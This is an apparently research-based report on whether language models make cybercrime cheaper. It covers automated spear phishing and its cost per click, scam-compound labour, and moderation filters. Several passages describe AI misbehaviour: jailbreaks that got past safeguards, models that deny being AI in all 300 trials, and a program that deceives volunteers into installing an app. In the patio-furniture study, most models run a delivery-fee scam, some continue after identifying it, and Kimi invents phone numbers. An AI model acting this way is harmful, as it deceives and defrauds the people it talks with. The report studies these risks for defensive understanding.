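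They borrowed a model of criminal innovation from earlier work that treats cybercrime as a kind of start-up business. A new technique first needs the right conditions to emerge. People then have to overcome barriers to entry, such as a lack of skill, and find a way to grow beyond the first experiments. Bottlenecks and competent defenders can hold them back. Eventually the market saturates because too many criminals are after the same victims or resources. In this model, a tool that makes it easier to start may change little if the bottleneck comes later. For many criminal businesses, Hughes and colleagues put the bottleneck in dull logistical work such as administration, dealing with customers and cashing out.

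The paper's title names two extremes. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", AI agents do the work of a criminal gang under one person's control. In "Vibercrime", chatbots help with code and routine tasks, but the business stays much the same. The researchers found some of both, in fairly mundane forms.

Criminals adopted the tools mainly for work that was already heavily automated and earned very little per unit. They ran social media bots and filled junk websites with generated articles to rank higher on Google and earn advertising money. Some used generated text, pictures and cloned voices in romance scams and in paid sexual chats under a false identity. Even there, people did much of the work by hand, partly to keep the platforms from detecting the automation.

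The researchers saw little sign of change in botnets, ransomware or attacks that knock websites offline. Beginners got little out of coding assistants and did better with ready-made scripts. From January 2026, forum members adopted Claude widely for programming, but the people who benefited already knew how to code. Many who finished a project complained that they couldn't make money from it. The researchers found no market for AI services that help with cashing out.

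There was some evidence of saturation too. From 2024, people running junk websites complained of falling income, which they blamed on Google's AI summaries and on people asking chatbots instead of searching. Many reacted by generating even more pages. In the romance and sexual-chat trade, forum members said potential victims now talked to chatbots instead, or had become suspicious of anything that looked automated. Some advised charging more for a real person. This is close to what Herley and Florêncio would predict, though the evidence comes from forum complaints, not financial records. Some of the trouble had other causes, such as the growth of OnlyFans.

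Hughes and colleagues viewed safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests, more positively than they had expected to. Forum members had some early success with jailbreaks, ways of getting round the safeguards, but grew frustrated after late 2024 because jailbreaks had become hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Downloadable models avoid that problem, but members found them slower and much worse. The "Dark AI" chatbots that sellers advertised for crime were mostly a disappointment, and people claiming to have developed one admitted that it was just a chatbot with no restrictions. The researchers also pointed to a service that sold fake nude pictures of women for $1 each in 2023. They reasoned that if customers would pay, the safeguards were making such pictures hard to produce at home.

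This is fair evidence that safeguards hinder beginners, but weaker evidence about large operations, which can spread the cost over more attempts. If finding a working jailbreak takes an hour a week at $20 an hour, it adds 20 cents to each attempt for someone who makes 100 attempts a week, and a fiftieth of a cent for someone who makes 100,000. Safeguards slow down the larger attacker only if they also interrupt the work, for instance by getting accounts closed. They also matter less as downloadable models improve.

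The study covers forums that anyone can join, so it misses invitation-only groups, private messages and Telegram channels outside its collection. Hughes and colleagues excluded organised crime and state hackers. They also said that their data offered little direct insight into corporate and consumer fraud, where AI use seemed confined to more professional groups. The scam compounds of Southeast Asia, which run the long conversations that a model could take over, therefore barely appear in the data. A compound that sets up a chatbot for its own staff has no reason to advertise it on a forum.

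The researchers respond that a real breakthrough would have produced guides and services for sale, as earlier ones did. That's reasonable for small-time crime, but a lack of discussion is hard to interpret. They took a decline in talk about generating articles as a sign that the method had begun to work and no longer needed discussing, yet they took the near absence of talk about agents running criminal logistics as a sign that few people were using them. One forum member remarked that the few who succeed would never want to draw attention to themselves.

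The study's doubts are also mostly about hacking. Hughes and colleagues say AI has been used far more for phishing emails, scam conversations and other routine material than for anything technical. So their evidence against the idea that chatbots turn novices into hackers is much stronger than their evidence against the idea that chatbots make fraud cheaper.

### Whether laundering still limits growth

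The business of moving stolen money has grown, which suggests that money mules no longer limit fraud as tightly as Florêncio and Herley believed in 2010. Bloomberg Law's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports estimates from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Chainalysis estimates that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, and that Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of it, about a fifth. A few years earlier these networks had a handful of active wallets, the accounts that hold cryptocurrency, and by 2025 they had nearly 1,800.

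Laundering capacity can evidently grow very fast, at least for criminals who deal in cryptocurrency. This is partly because cryptocurrency payments are irreversible. A victim who buys coins and sends them to a fake investment site has done what the mule used to do, so the launderer only has to hide where the money came from. However, the $82 billion covers all kinds of crime, so no one can tell from it how much came from fraud or from people using language models. The growth might also mean that launderers are still catching up with demand.

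Attackers who lack ways to launder money can pay a laundering industry to do it, and they can still break even when the fee is quite high. The four-cent email in the earlier example breaks even at one success in 25,000 if launderers charge nothing, and at one in 12,500 if they take half the proceeds. When a model writes the emails and sending them is free, the required success rate falls 80-fold, and launderers would have to take almost 99 cents of every dollar to cancel out that drop.

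That reasoning applies to attackers who can find a launderer willing to deal with them, as a large scam operation probably can. Somebody with a laptop and a few hundred stolen bank passwords may still have to look for mules, and for that person the 2010 argument holds up fairly well.

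## Whether automatic personalisation makes spear phishing succeed more often

In two experiments published in 2026, software researched and wrote emails that 10% of recipients clicked on in one experiment and 54% in the other.

### The experiment at a German university

Czybik and colleagues ran the larger experiment as part of the regular phishing training at TU Braunschweig, a German university. Their list had 7,741 employees, about 4,010 of whom had some public information linked to their email address. For these people, software read the first five web results for the address, wrote a short profile, picked a suitable fictitious sender and composed an email. Most of the emails were typical of a university, such as conference invitations and offers to collaborate.

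For comparison, a senior phishing researcher wrote personal emails to 100 randomly chosen people, using the same fictitious senders. The researcher had five minutes to read about each person and two minutes to write the email. Everyone else got one of two generic emails, either a fake password notice adapted from earlier training or a staff survey invitation written by a language model.

| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
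|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, automated | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personal, written by hand | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by a model | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by hand | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

(The 10.0% is a share of the emails sent, and the other rates are shares of the emails delivered. On the second basis, the automated emails got 10.4%.)

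Each automated email took about 45 seconds of computing. The whole batch cost around $120, or just under three cents per email, mostly to rent a graphics card. The human was far slower but got more than twice the click rate. Some of that gap may have closed since, because the researchers used small open models that they could run themselves. When they tried ChatGPT on a few volunteers, it wrote better profiles.

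### How much personalisation added

Czybik and colleagues report that personalisation almost tripled the click rate. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the lead researchers' institute, gives a factor of 2.4. Both figures are probably too high, because they compare different groups of people. Employees with no public information about them could only be sent generic emails, and they clicked on these less often than other employees did.

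The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information, which allows a fairer comparison. Of these people, 32 (5.3%) clicked. The automated personal emails were clicked 1.9 times as often, but with only 32 clicks on the generic emails, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.7. The topics also differed, and an academic might be more likely to click on a conference invitation than a password notice even if the invitation didn't mention their work.

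The people with the most public information were the least likely to click on a personalised email, which surprised the researchers. The table splits recipients into three groups by profile length and also gives the combined click rate for both kinds of generic email.

| Public profile | Automated personal email | Generic email |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% |
| Long | 6.3% | 5.5% |

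Personalisation roughly doubled the click rate for people with short or medium profiles and did almost nothing for people with long ones. Czybik and colleagues attribute this to the software, which stuck to the facts and wrote short, specific emails when it had little material, but paraphrased more and drifted away from the person's actual interests when it had a lot. They compared the wording at each stage and found that profiles reused much less of the source text when there was more of it. But the reuse of wording from profile to email hardly differed. The typical email contained 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a shorter one, which seems too small a difference to halve the click rate.

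The recipients with long profiles may also have differed from the others, perhaps by being more senior and used to ignoring conference invitations. They don't seem to have been more careful in general, since they clicked on generic emails about as often as everyone else, but each figure for generic emails in the table rests on only 10 to 12 clicks. Nobody can assign people long or short public profiles at random, so this experiment can't show whether differences between the recipients explain the result.

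Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of extra detail more directly in *Engineered Persuasion*. They asked 180 American workers for facts about their jobs, then had GPT-4o use these facts to write each worker phishing emails at four levels of detail. The lowest level mentioned only the workplace, and the highest added a coworker and a shared project. The participants knew that all the emails were simulated phishing and said what they would do with each one. The odds of saying they would click rose by 28% per level, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest. With each level, participants rated the emails only 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale.

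Francia and colleagues' participants supplied the facts about themselves, while the software in Braunschweig had to work them out from web pages. Some participants still became suspicious when a detail was wrong or vague, or when the email was an odd way to raise that subject. *Artificial Scams* (Maroni, 2026) similarly found that, among students in Milan, getting the recipient's name right was essential and a relevant topic raised the click rate. However, Maroni recruited the personal and generic groups in different ways, so the overall gap between them is hard to interpret. Extra detail seems to help as long as it is correct, which gives some support to Czybik and colleagues' explanation.

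### Spam filters and advance warnings

One of the conditions in Braunschweig made clicking more likely, but a warning made it less likely. A week before the first email, all the employees got a message announcing phishing training, with links to teaching material and an instruction to delete anything suspicious. Czybik and colleagues consider their rates a lower bound because people who got no warning in an earlier field experiment clicked more often.

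But the university had also told its spam filter to let the researchers' server through. The click rates therefore show what people do with emails that reach them, whereas a filter would stop some of a real attacker's emails. Czybik and colleagues report that the university's commercial filter and security system flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails in a test, but they say very little about how they ran it. They also note that a filter could have caught the campaign by its sender names, which the emails reused. A campaign of thousands of emails gives a filter more patterns to find than a single email does.

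### Why volunteers clicked far more often

Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 students and researchers through flyers and university mailing lists, offering a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. The volunteers stated their university and field, and they expected "targeted marketing emails". The team divided them at random into four groups:

- An adapted spam email about a workshop got clicks from 12%.
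- An email by human experts got 54%.
- Emails that software researched and wrote got 54%.
- Emails by the same software, with human corrections, got 56%.

The software started from what the volunteers had said about themselves, searched the web for more, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write each volunteer's email. The software found the right person and enough useful information 88% of the time.

The matching 54% figures are weak evidence that software writes as well as an expert. Each group had about 25 people, so the true rates could easily differ by more than 20 percentage points. The experts wrote one email, offering places on a broad research project, and sent it to their whole group, so the software wasn't tested against a person tailoring each message. A formatting mistake also stretched the link across 25 extra words in 11 of the 24 copies of the expert email. Eight of those 11 recipients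 clicked, compared with 5 of the other 13. The human did clearly better than the software in the Braunschweig comparison, which was fairer to the human.

Human-written emails also did better in an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024). Among 112 participants, emails by GPT-4 had click rates of 30–44%, compared with 69–79% for emails that people wrote using a method based on psychological research. Software may have caught up with people between the two studies, or the human-written email in the later study may have been worse than the earlier ones.

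The gap between 54% and 10% is too large to be explained by small samples, since even allowing for chance, Heiding and colleagues' true rate for automated emails was probably above 35%. The main cause is probably who got the emails and what they expected. The volunteers had asked for emails based on their interests, so they were expecting offers related to their field, while the employees had recently read a warning about phishing. The volunteers also seem to have been more willing to click in general, since even crude spam worked about three times as often on them as generic emails did in Braunschweig. Heiding and colleagues also used a stronger model and knew each person's field, while Czybik and colleagues started with only an address.

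Click rates also vary a lot between workplaces. Czybik and colleagues cite an experiment by Weinz and colleagues in which model-written emails with no personal details got click rates above 30%, particularly at smaller companies.

For a real campaign, 10% is the better starting estimate, because attackers write to people who haven't signed up for anything. It could well be too low where staff have had no warning or the attacker uses a better model, and too high where a filter blocks many of the emails. The 54% figure is closer to an upper limit, for people who expect this kind of email from a stranger.

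### Cost per click

The table compares the methods assuming that each email costs one cent to send and labour costs $20 an hour. Heiding and colleagues based their one-cent estimate on the price of replacing domains that spam filters have blocked. The Braunschweig rates are shares of all emails sent, because an attacker pays for the undelivered ones too.

| Recipients | Email | Cost per email | Click rate | Cost per click |
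|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Generic, written by hand | $0.01 | 3.6% | $0.27 |
| Employees | Generic, written by a model | $0.01 | 3.0% | $0.33 |
| Employees | Personal, automated | $0.04 | 10.0% | $0.40 |
| Employees | Personal, written by hand | $2.34 | 24.0% | $9.76 |
| Volunteers | Adapted spam | $0.01 | 12% | $0.09 |
| Volunteers | Personal, automated | $0.05 | 54% | $0.09 |
| Volunteers | Automated, with human corrections | $0.94 | 56% | $1.69 |
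| Volunteers | One expert email for the whole group | $0.43 | 54% | $0.79 |

Automation cuts the cost of a click by about 96% compared with having a person write each email, but it saves no money over generic phishing in either experiment. If generic emails are given the fairer click rate of 5.3%, automated personal emails cost less per click only if sending each email costs more than about 3.5 cents.

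Personalisation can still be worth the money, because an attacker has a limited number of people to write to. At a company with 5,000 employees, the attacker can get more clicks from the same people by personalising the emails. Based on the Braunschweig figures, personalising 100 emails costs an extra $3 and produces between four and five more clicks, or about 65 cents per extra click.

The cost of writing a phishing email has not fallen much since 2023. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023) describes an early demonstration by Hazell, who generated phishing emails for more than 600 British members of parliament and put the cost at $10 per thousand, or one cent each. Hazell did not measure whether the emails worked. The cost per email was higher in both of the 2026 studies. Their systems did more research on each person, which probably offset any savings from cheaper models.

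### From a click to a loss

Heiding and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would earn. They multiplied the click rate by the share of clicks that lead to money and by $136, an industry estimate of what one successful attack brings in, then subtracted the cost of the emails and the value of the attacker's time. They found no credible figure for the share of clicks that lead to money, so they used the share of website visitors who become customers, a figure from marketing. This was 0.6% in the worst industry, 2.35% in the middle and 7.9% in the best.

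With the middle figure and an average American wage, automated phishing earned $65.70 an hour more than an ordinary job would, and expert phishing earned $31.10 an hour less. This gap depends heavily on the model's assumption that experts spend 30 minutes on every email, although they sent the same one to 24 people. Dividing the half hour among those 24 people gives 75 seconds each, and the experts would then earn about $48 an hour more than the ordinary job. Heiding and colleagues point out that one email wouldn't suit a larger and more varied group. Software can tailor each email, so its advantage should grow with the number of targets.

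Building the software also costs an estimated $16,120. At an average global wage, the attacker would recover this after 2,832 emails with the highest marketing rate, 9,878 with the middle one and 45,860 with the lowest. These numbers assume that 54% of people click. If only 10% click, the attacker needs about 16,000 emails with the highest rate and 69,000 with the middle one, and loses money on every email with the lowest.

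The next table shows the profit from 10,000 emails at the Braunschweig click rates, excluding the cost of the software. It uses the fairer 5.3% for generic emails and keeps the $136, the one-cent sending cost and the $20 wage.

| Share of clicks that lead to money | Generic | Personal, automated | Personal, written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | $340 | $410 | −$21,500 |
| 2.35% | $1,600 | $2,790 | −$15,800 |
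| 7.9% | $5,630 | $10,300 | $2,350 |

Automation turns personalised emails from unprofitable to profitable in two of the three rows, but their profit is never quite double that of generic emails. If few clicks lead to money, automation adds very little.

Under the same assumptions, automated personalised emails break even when 1 in 3,400 succeeds. If 10% of recipients click, 1 click in 340 has to bring in money. Hand-written emails break even when 1 in 58 succeeds, so even with their higher click rate, about 1 click in 14 has to bring in money.

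These figures don't include the cost of any work after the click, and Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that this omission probably makes their profit estimates too high. If the attacker spends five minutes on each person who clicks, trying out a password or moving money, the average automated email costs about 17 cents more and p* rises from 1 in 3,400 to 1 in 660. The attacker then needs 1 click in 66 to bring in money to break even. They still make a profit at the middle marketing rate but lose money at the lowest.

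Oest and colleagues linked 7.42% of phishing-page visitors to later fraud. This is the best real measurement, and it is close to the top of the marketing range. PhishingBox adds that the true share is probably higher, because the researchers couldn't identify many of the visitors. However, those pages targeted accounts that a thief could take money from, and someone who clicks on a fake conference invitation is still far from handing over a bank password.

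The profit table also assumes that a click on a personal email is worth as much as any other, which may not be true. A Utrecht University thesis, *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, describes a simulated phishing campaign at a professional services firm that recorded who clicked and who went on to complete the requested action. Personalised emails did better on both measures than the firm's earlier generic ones, but emails tailored to the organisation led to more completed actions than emails tailored to the individual. If that holds elsewhere, some of the extra clicks that individual details attract come from people who then don't complete the action.

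### How much real phishing models write

Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda have produced the best estimate of how much real phishing comes from language models. They ran software that detects model-written text on malicious emails Barracuda had caught. People almost certainly wrote all the emails sent before ChatGPT came out, so the team could use those to check how often the software mistook human writing for a model's. By April 2025, Channel Insider reports, models were writing 51% of spam but only 14% of business email compromise, in which a scammer poses as a boss or supplier to get an employee to send money.

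Security vendors often give much higher numbers. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, repeat a claim by KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, that 82% of phishing emails use language models. Companies that sell protection benefit from alarming numbers, and an inaccurate detector can easily produce one. A detector that wrongly flags 20% of human writing would attribute 20% of emails to models even if people wrote them all. The 51% and 14% figures are more believable because the team checked for this error. Barracuda also sells protection, but it did this research with two universities.

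Those estimates cover only emails that Barracuda caught, so they could miss the best ones. The recipients were mostly in countries where English is widely spoken, according to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025). The shares were still rising when the data ended, so they are probably higher now.

Attackers can also use a model to write an email without researching the recipient. Hao, the study's lead author, told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly using AI to fix typos and grammar, "rather than altering attack strategies". Barracuda also found what looked like reworded versions of the same spam, perhaps sent to test which got past filters and drew more clicks. In early 2025, criminals seem to have used models mostly to improve bulk email, the kind of phishing that already took the least effort to write.

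A shift towards automatic spear phishing should increase the share of phishing emails that are personalised. Czybik and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Barracuda, a security vendor, that spear phishing made up 0.1% of phishing emails. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026) reported that phishing emails often mention job roles, reporting structures and social media activity, but gave no figure. It also reported that 18% of the malicious emails identified in 2025 were conversational attacks, which often ask for a reply instead of a click, so click rates don't measure how well they work.

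## Whether a model can hold the conversation that romance and payment scams need

A romance scammer needs the target to keep answering for days or weeks, and until recently a person had to write every reply. Smaller payment scams, such as charging a delivery fee for furniture that doesn't exist, need a shorter conversation but earn much less from each victim. In both kinds of scam, the time spent writing replies limited how many people a scammer could talk to.

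Criminal groups in Southeast Asia got around this limit with forced labour. They run romance-baiting scams from large guarded compounds. Fortune (2025) describes labourers there sending messages for 12 to 16 hours a day. Fake job advertisements lured many of them in, and they can't leave.

### How a compound divides the work

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 scam insiders and 5 victims between 2022 and 2025 for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found many of the insiders through charities and survivor networks, so people who had escaped and sought help were probably overrepresented.

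Gressel and colleagues divide the scam into three stages: Hook, Line and Sinker. In the Hook, workers contact many people through dating profiles or texts that seem to have been sent to the wrong number. Within a few conversations, they have to find out each person's job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience. They drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep raising doubts. Herley's model predicts this kind of screening when conversations take labour.

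In the Line stage, a worker builds trust by playing a wealthy, attractive character, becoming part of the target's daily routine and gradually bringing up investing. Much of this follows a script. In Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025), a former worker named Okindo recalls scripts that set out a week day by day, including when to mention cryptocurrency. Bosses beat workers who missed their quotas.

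In the Sinker, a senior scammer takes over and gets the victim to deposit money on a fake investment site. The site shows large profits, and the scammers often let the victim withdraw a little real money at first. They then press for bigger deposits and invent fees when the victim tries to get the money out.

The researchers mapped the staff of one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. Of these, 87% worked on the Hook and Line. The other 13% ran the Sinker, managed the division, laundered money and looked after the technology. Other divisions may split their staff differently, but 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic handovers from one worker to another.

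Software that did all the Hook and Line work would save less than 87% of the division's staff costs, because senior people presumably cost more. If each senior person costs five times as much as a low-level worker, the Hook and Line account for only 57% of those costs. Getting that work for nothing would then cut the break-even success rate to just under half its previous level.

### What workers already use models for

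From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues also asked insiders about AI. All 34 people they asked said they used ChatGPT every day. They used it to polish messages, translate them and draft replies from the chat so far. Fewer than 35% reported experimenting with more automation, such as having a model write replies to several targets at once. Nobody described a model running the whole Line stage. Insiders said the main obstacle was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for the models.

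*Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026) examines software that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines said they used. One program, KT Smart Translation, translates chats in more than 100 languages and lets Chinese-speaking supervisors read them. It also has a chatbot that helps workers pose as experts. Another, SCRM Champion, gathers messages from 15 platforms on one screen, writes automatic replies and helps workers pass targets to each other. A third monitors the workers' computers. Most of these findings come from code and marketing material, which don't show how often scammers used each feature.

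Apart from the automatic replies, these features speed up workers or make them easier to control, but a person still has to run the conversation. The forum users discussed earlier also did much of their romance-scam work by hand.

### A week of texting with a person and a model

To test whether a model could do the Line stage alone, Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers from a university community and its networks, telling them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One was a member of the university's staff. The other was a program built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o that kept track of earlier conversations and imitated the way people text. The volunteers didn't know that one of them was a program.

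Both partners followed a plan based on real scam playbooks but kept the conversations platonic. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless mobile app. The app stood in for the fake investment platform, because the researchers couldn't ethically take anyone's money.

Of the 32 people who started, 22 finished. They rated the program higher than the human on overall trust, and a gap that large would be unlikely if they trusted both equally (p = 0.007). The difference was clear for emotional trust (p = 0.004) but weaker for reliability (p = 0.076). They also sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the program. The program got 46% of them (about 10 people) to install its app, while the human got 18% (about 4).

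The evidence on installations is weaker than the evidence on trust. Every volunteer got both requests, so the comparison depends on how many people agreed to only one. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the program's, a difference this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If nobody installed both, it would occur about 18% of the time.

The requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle app, while the program recommended a productivity app that its character had supposedly helped to improve. Some people may have preferred one app, or been more willing to do a favour for someone who had worked on it.

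The human partners were probably much worse than real scammers, as Gressel and colleagues acknowledge. They had six hours of training and chatted as part of their normal jobs, whereas a compound worker may have months of practice and faces violence for failing. The volunteers had agreed to talk every day, and both partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team. Installing an app for such a partner is a much smaller step than sending savings to a stranger.

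The study is good evidence that a program can keep up a friendly text relationship for a week with people who believe it is human, and some evidence that the program was better company than briefly trained staff. The 46% is not an estimate of how many people would lose money, and a study of 22 volunteers can't show whether a model would beat an experienced scammer over several months. But both models are now old, and a newer one might do better.

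When the researchers revealed that one partner was a program, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, because some volunteers had noticed odd moments at the time and explained them away. One had asked whether the partner was using AI and accepted a denial. But the result also suggests that the signs were noticeable, so people who expect a program might catch it more often.

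The researchers gave three models the instructions for playing a human character, then asked them directly whether they were AI. They put five versions of the question to each model, 20 times per version, and the models denied being AI all 300 times.

### Why filters missed the friendly messages

Gressel and colleagues also ran three moderation filters, which developers use to catch harmful text, on 250 romance-baiting conversations written by GPT-4.1. Each conversation covered seven days of the Hook and Line stages, and specialists in these scams checked a sample.

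| Filter | Romance-baiting conversations flagged | Tax scams flagged | Overpayment scams flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 2.0% | 97.6% | 75.6% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 18.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Google's Perspective | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |

None of the flags on the romance-baiting conversations related to the scam. OpenAI's tool, for example, classified a joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. The researchers therefore put the true detection rate at zero.

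The OpenAI and Google filters mainly detect abusive language, and the conversations stopped before the Sinker, so there was little in any single message to flag. Llama Guard did well on tax scams, where the messages contained threats and urgent demands.

A company that runs a model can look at more than one message. OpenAI reconstructed how one romance-baiting group used its models, starting with comments on targets' social media posts, often about golf. The group then seems to have moved to short private messages and, often within days, to a secure messaging app. OpenAI could see this pattern because it had the group's requests, although it couldn't see everything that happened to the text afterwards. A group that runs a downloaded model on its own computers leaves no such record with the developer.

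### Ten models and a free patio set

Squire's study of marketplace scams instead tested whether models would agree to take part. The seller lists patio furniture for free, discourages pickup and asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance. Hesitant buyers can pay $35 now and $35 on delivery. In the real scam, nothing arrives. The instructions described this arrangement without calling it a scam, and Squire used no jailbreak.

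Ten models each played the seller in 120 conversations, and the same model played the buyer. There were four types of buyer, from one who found the fee normal to one who didn't like sending money to strangers. The buyer paid something in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%).

| Model | Conversations played, of 120 | Buyer paid | Share of played conversations | Payments from the most guarded buyer, of 30 | Cost per payment, at most |
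|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi | 107 | 99 | 93% | 19 | 3.8 cents |
| Muse | 65 | 58 | 89% | 0 | 3.4 cents |
| DeepSeek | 119 | 104 | 87% | 15 | 0.1 cents |
| GLM | 120 | 102 | 85% | 12 | 0.4 cents |
| Nemotron | 120 | 92 | 77% | 3 | 0.3 cents |
| GPT | 120 | 90 | 75% | 0 | 5.4 cents |
| Qwen | 120 | 89 | 74% | 1 | 0.4 cents |
| Sonnet | 120 | 78 | 65% | 0 | 2.6 cents |
| Opus | 113 | 25 | 22% | 0 | 13.3 cents |
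| Grok | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

A conversation counts as "played" if the seller didn't drop out by refusing the task or warning the buyer. Grok refused every time. Muse stopped and warned the buyer in 55 conversations, but when it played, the buyer usually paid. Opus mostly stayed in the role of seller and let the buyer pay on delivery in 88 conversations. Counting only refusals would have made Opus look almost as dangerous as GLM.

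Recognising the scam didn't always stop a model. In 133 conversations, the seller's reasoning or messages identified a possible scam and the buyer still paid. Sonnet was the seller in 65 of these, and in one it reasoned that it did intend to deliver the furniture. Squire points out that the models were judging their own honesty rather than the risk to the buyer.

The buyers were also models, and their instructions said that they wanted the furniture, that they were in a simulation and what would persuade them to pay. The most guarded buyer was willing to pay once the seller seemed to be a person who could be found. Kimi invented a phone number in 16 of the conversations with that buyer and got paid in all 16. This strongly suggests that Kimi will invent a phone number, but it is very weak evidence that a real person would pay after seeing one.

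The ranking is also hard to interpret because the same model played both seller and buyer. Kimi may be an unusually willing seller, an unusually trusting buyer or both. The refusals and warnings are easier to interpret because they are the seller's own actions.

A scammer can pick whichever model works best, so the average across the ten models doesn't matter to them. DeepSeek, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM were the cheapest per payment, and together they refused once in 480 conversations. Grok's refusals protect people only from scammers who don't switch to another model. The forum users who struggled with safeguards show that refusals can get in the way, but a request to sell furniture looks so ordinary that most of these models complied.

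### What a conversation costs

At about 1.5 cents per conversation and $35 per payment, the seller breaks even if roughly 1 conversation in 2,300 ends in payment. The true break-even rate is a little lower, because the 1.5 cents also covered the buyer's side of the conversation.

A romance scam takes far more messages. Squire's successful conversations typically ended by the third turn, so a scammer's message cost very roughly 0.2 cents. At 40 messages a day, a model would cost about 8 cents per target per day. This is an underestimate because the model must process more text before each reply as a conversation gets longer.

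Compound workers are also much cheaper than ordinary employees. In the Associated Press's *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar, says he chatted with more than 100 people at a time on a typical shift. If such a worker costs the compound $30 a day, including food and guards, each target costs 30 cents a day. Someone working from home for $20 an hour who held ten conversations at once over a ten-hour day would cost $20 per target a day.

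The table extends these figures to four-week conversations and uses $5,000 as the amount the scammers keep from each victim. The $30, the ten conversations and the $5,000 are invented.

| Who writes the messages | Cost per target per day | Cost over four weeks | Share that must pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person at home, $20 an hour | $20 | $560 | 1 in 9 |
| Compound worker | $0.30 | $8.40 | 1 in 600 |
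| Model | $0.08 | $2.24 | 1 in 2,200 |

On these assumptions, a model cuts costs by 99.6% for the person at home but by only about three-quarters for the compound. If the long chat history made each message four times as expensive, the compound would save nothing. The insiders' claim that trafficked labour was cheaper than a model is therefore plausible, especially at 2024 and 2025 prices.

### Accounts, video calls and the final stage

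Squire left out the cost of the accounts, the marketplace listing and the transfer of the money. For a $35 scam, these could easily cost more than the conversation. If an account costs $10 and lasts for 20 conversations before the marketplace closes it, it adds 50 cents to the cost of each conversation. The break-even rate then rises from 1 in 2,300 to about 1 in 70.

The cost of accounts matters less when each victim loses thousands of dollars. Gressel and colleagues report that compounds pay $70 to $100 for the identity documents behind a profile, which is $0.70 to $1 per target if the profile is used on 100 people. Di Girolamo also found services selling phone numbers in bulk and tools meant to stop platforms from linking a scammer's accounts.

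Video calls still take up somebody's time, because a person has to be on camera. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that compounds routinely use face-swapping software for short calls that "prove" the character is real. With the software, the person on camera no longer has to look like the profile photos. These calls are rare, so a few people can make them for a large number of targets.

The final stage is a bigger obstacle to full automation. Insiders consistently said it was too important to leave to software, because one mistake could waste weeks of work. A group also has a financial reason to keep its specialists until a model is almost as good as they are. Suppose a victim at this stage could lose $20,000, and a specialist succeeds 30% of the time and a model 25%. Using the model would cost the group an average of $1,000 per victim, far more than it would save on a few hours of the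 specialist's pay.

Specialists can then become the bottleneck. If software produces ten times as many trusting targets and the group has the same number of specialists, most of those targets will have to wait or go to someone less skilled. The group could also choose to pursue only the richest targets.

Scammers also still have to move the money, and a large group has help with this. *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026) reports a United Nations finding that the region's criminal groups share financial and operational infrastructure across different kinds of crime.

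### Whether compounds are replacing their workers

So far, there is little sign that models are replacing the people who hold these conversations. In July 2026, the UN's migration agency warned of a dramatic increase in the number of people forced to work in scam compounds. According to The Straits Times' *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (2026), the agency said that compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos employed as many as 300,000 people and that traffickers had recruited people from more than 80 countries. It estimated that tens of thousands of people had been trafficked.

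Individual sites are also large. *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border where 10,000 workers scammed people* (Wu, 2026) describes a complex covering about 197 acres. The Associated Press found from satellite images that criminal groups had built at least 25 new compounds in Myanmar since a crackdown in autumn 2025. Groups that expected to replace their workers with models within months would have little reason to build so many, although some of the new sites may only make up for ones the authorities had closed.

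Neal Jetton, who runs Interpol's cybercrime directorate, had seen no fall in trafficking by early 2026. In Bloomberg's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in South-East Asia, dupe more victims* (2026), he predicts a fall because transporting people and bribing officials is a lot of work. He expects compounds to keep needing recruiters, engineers and people to handle the money, but fewer "worker bees".

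The number of workers can rise even when software makes each one more productive. If a tool lets each worker handle twice as many targets, each worker brings in more money, and the compound has a reason to acquire more of them. Koorimannil's records suggest how software can extend one worker's reach. In one month, Koorimannil, a Malayalam speaker from southern India, used software built on American AI models to target about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries, including a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a pastry chef in Turkey. Most of them can't have received much more than an opening message, but without translation software Koorimannil could hardly have talked to many of those who replied.

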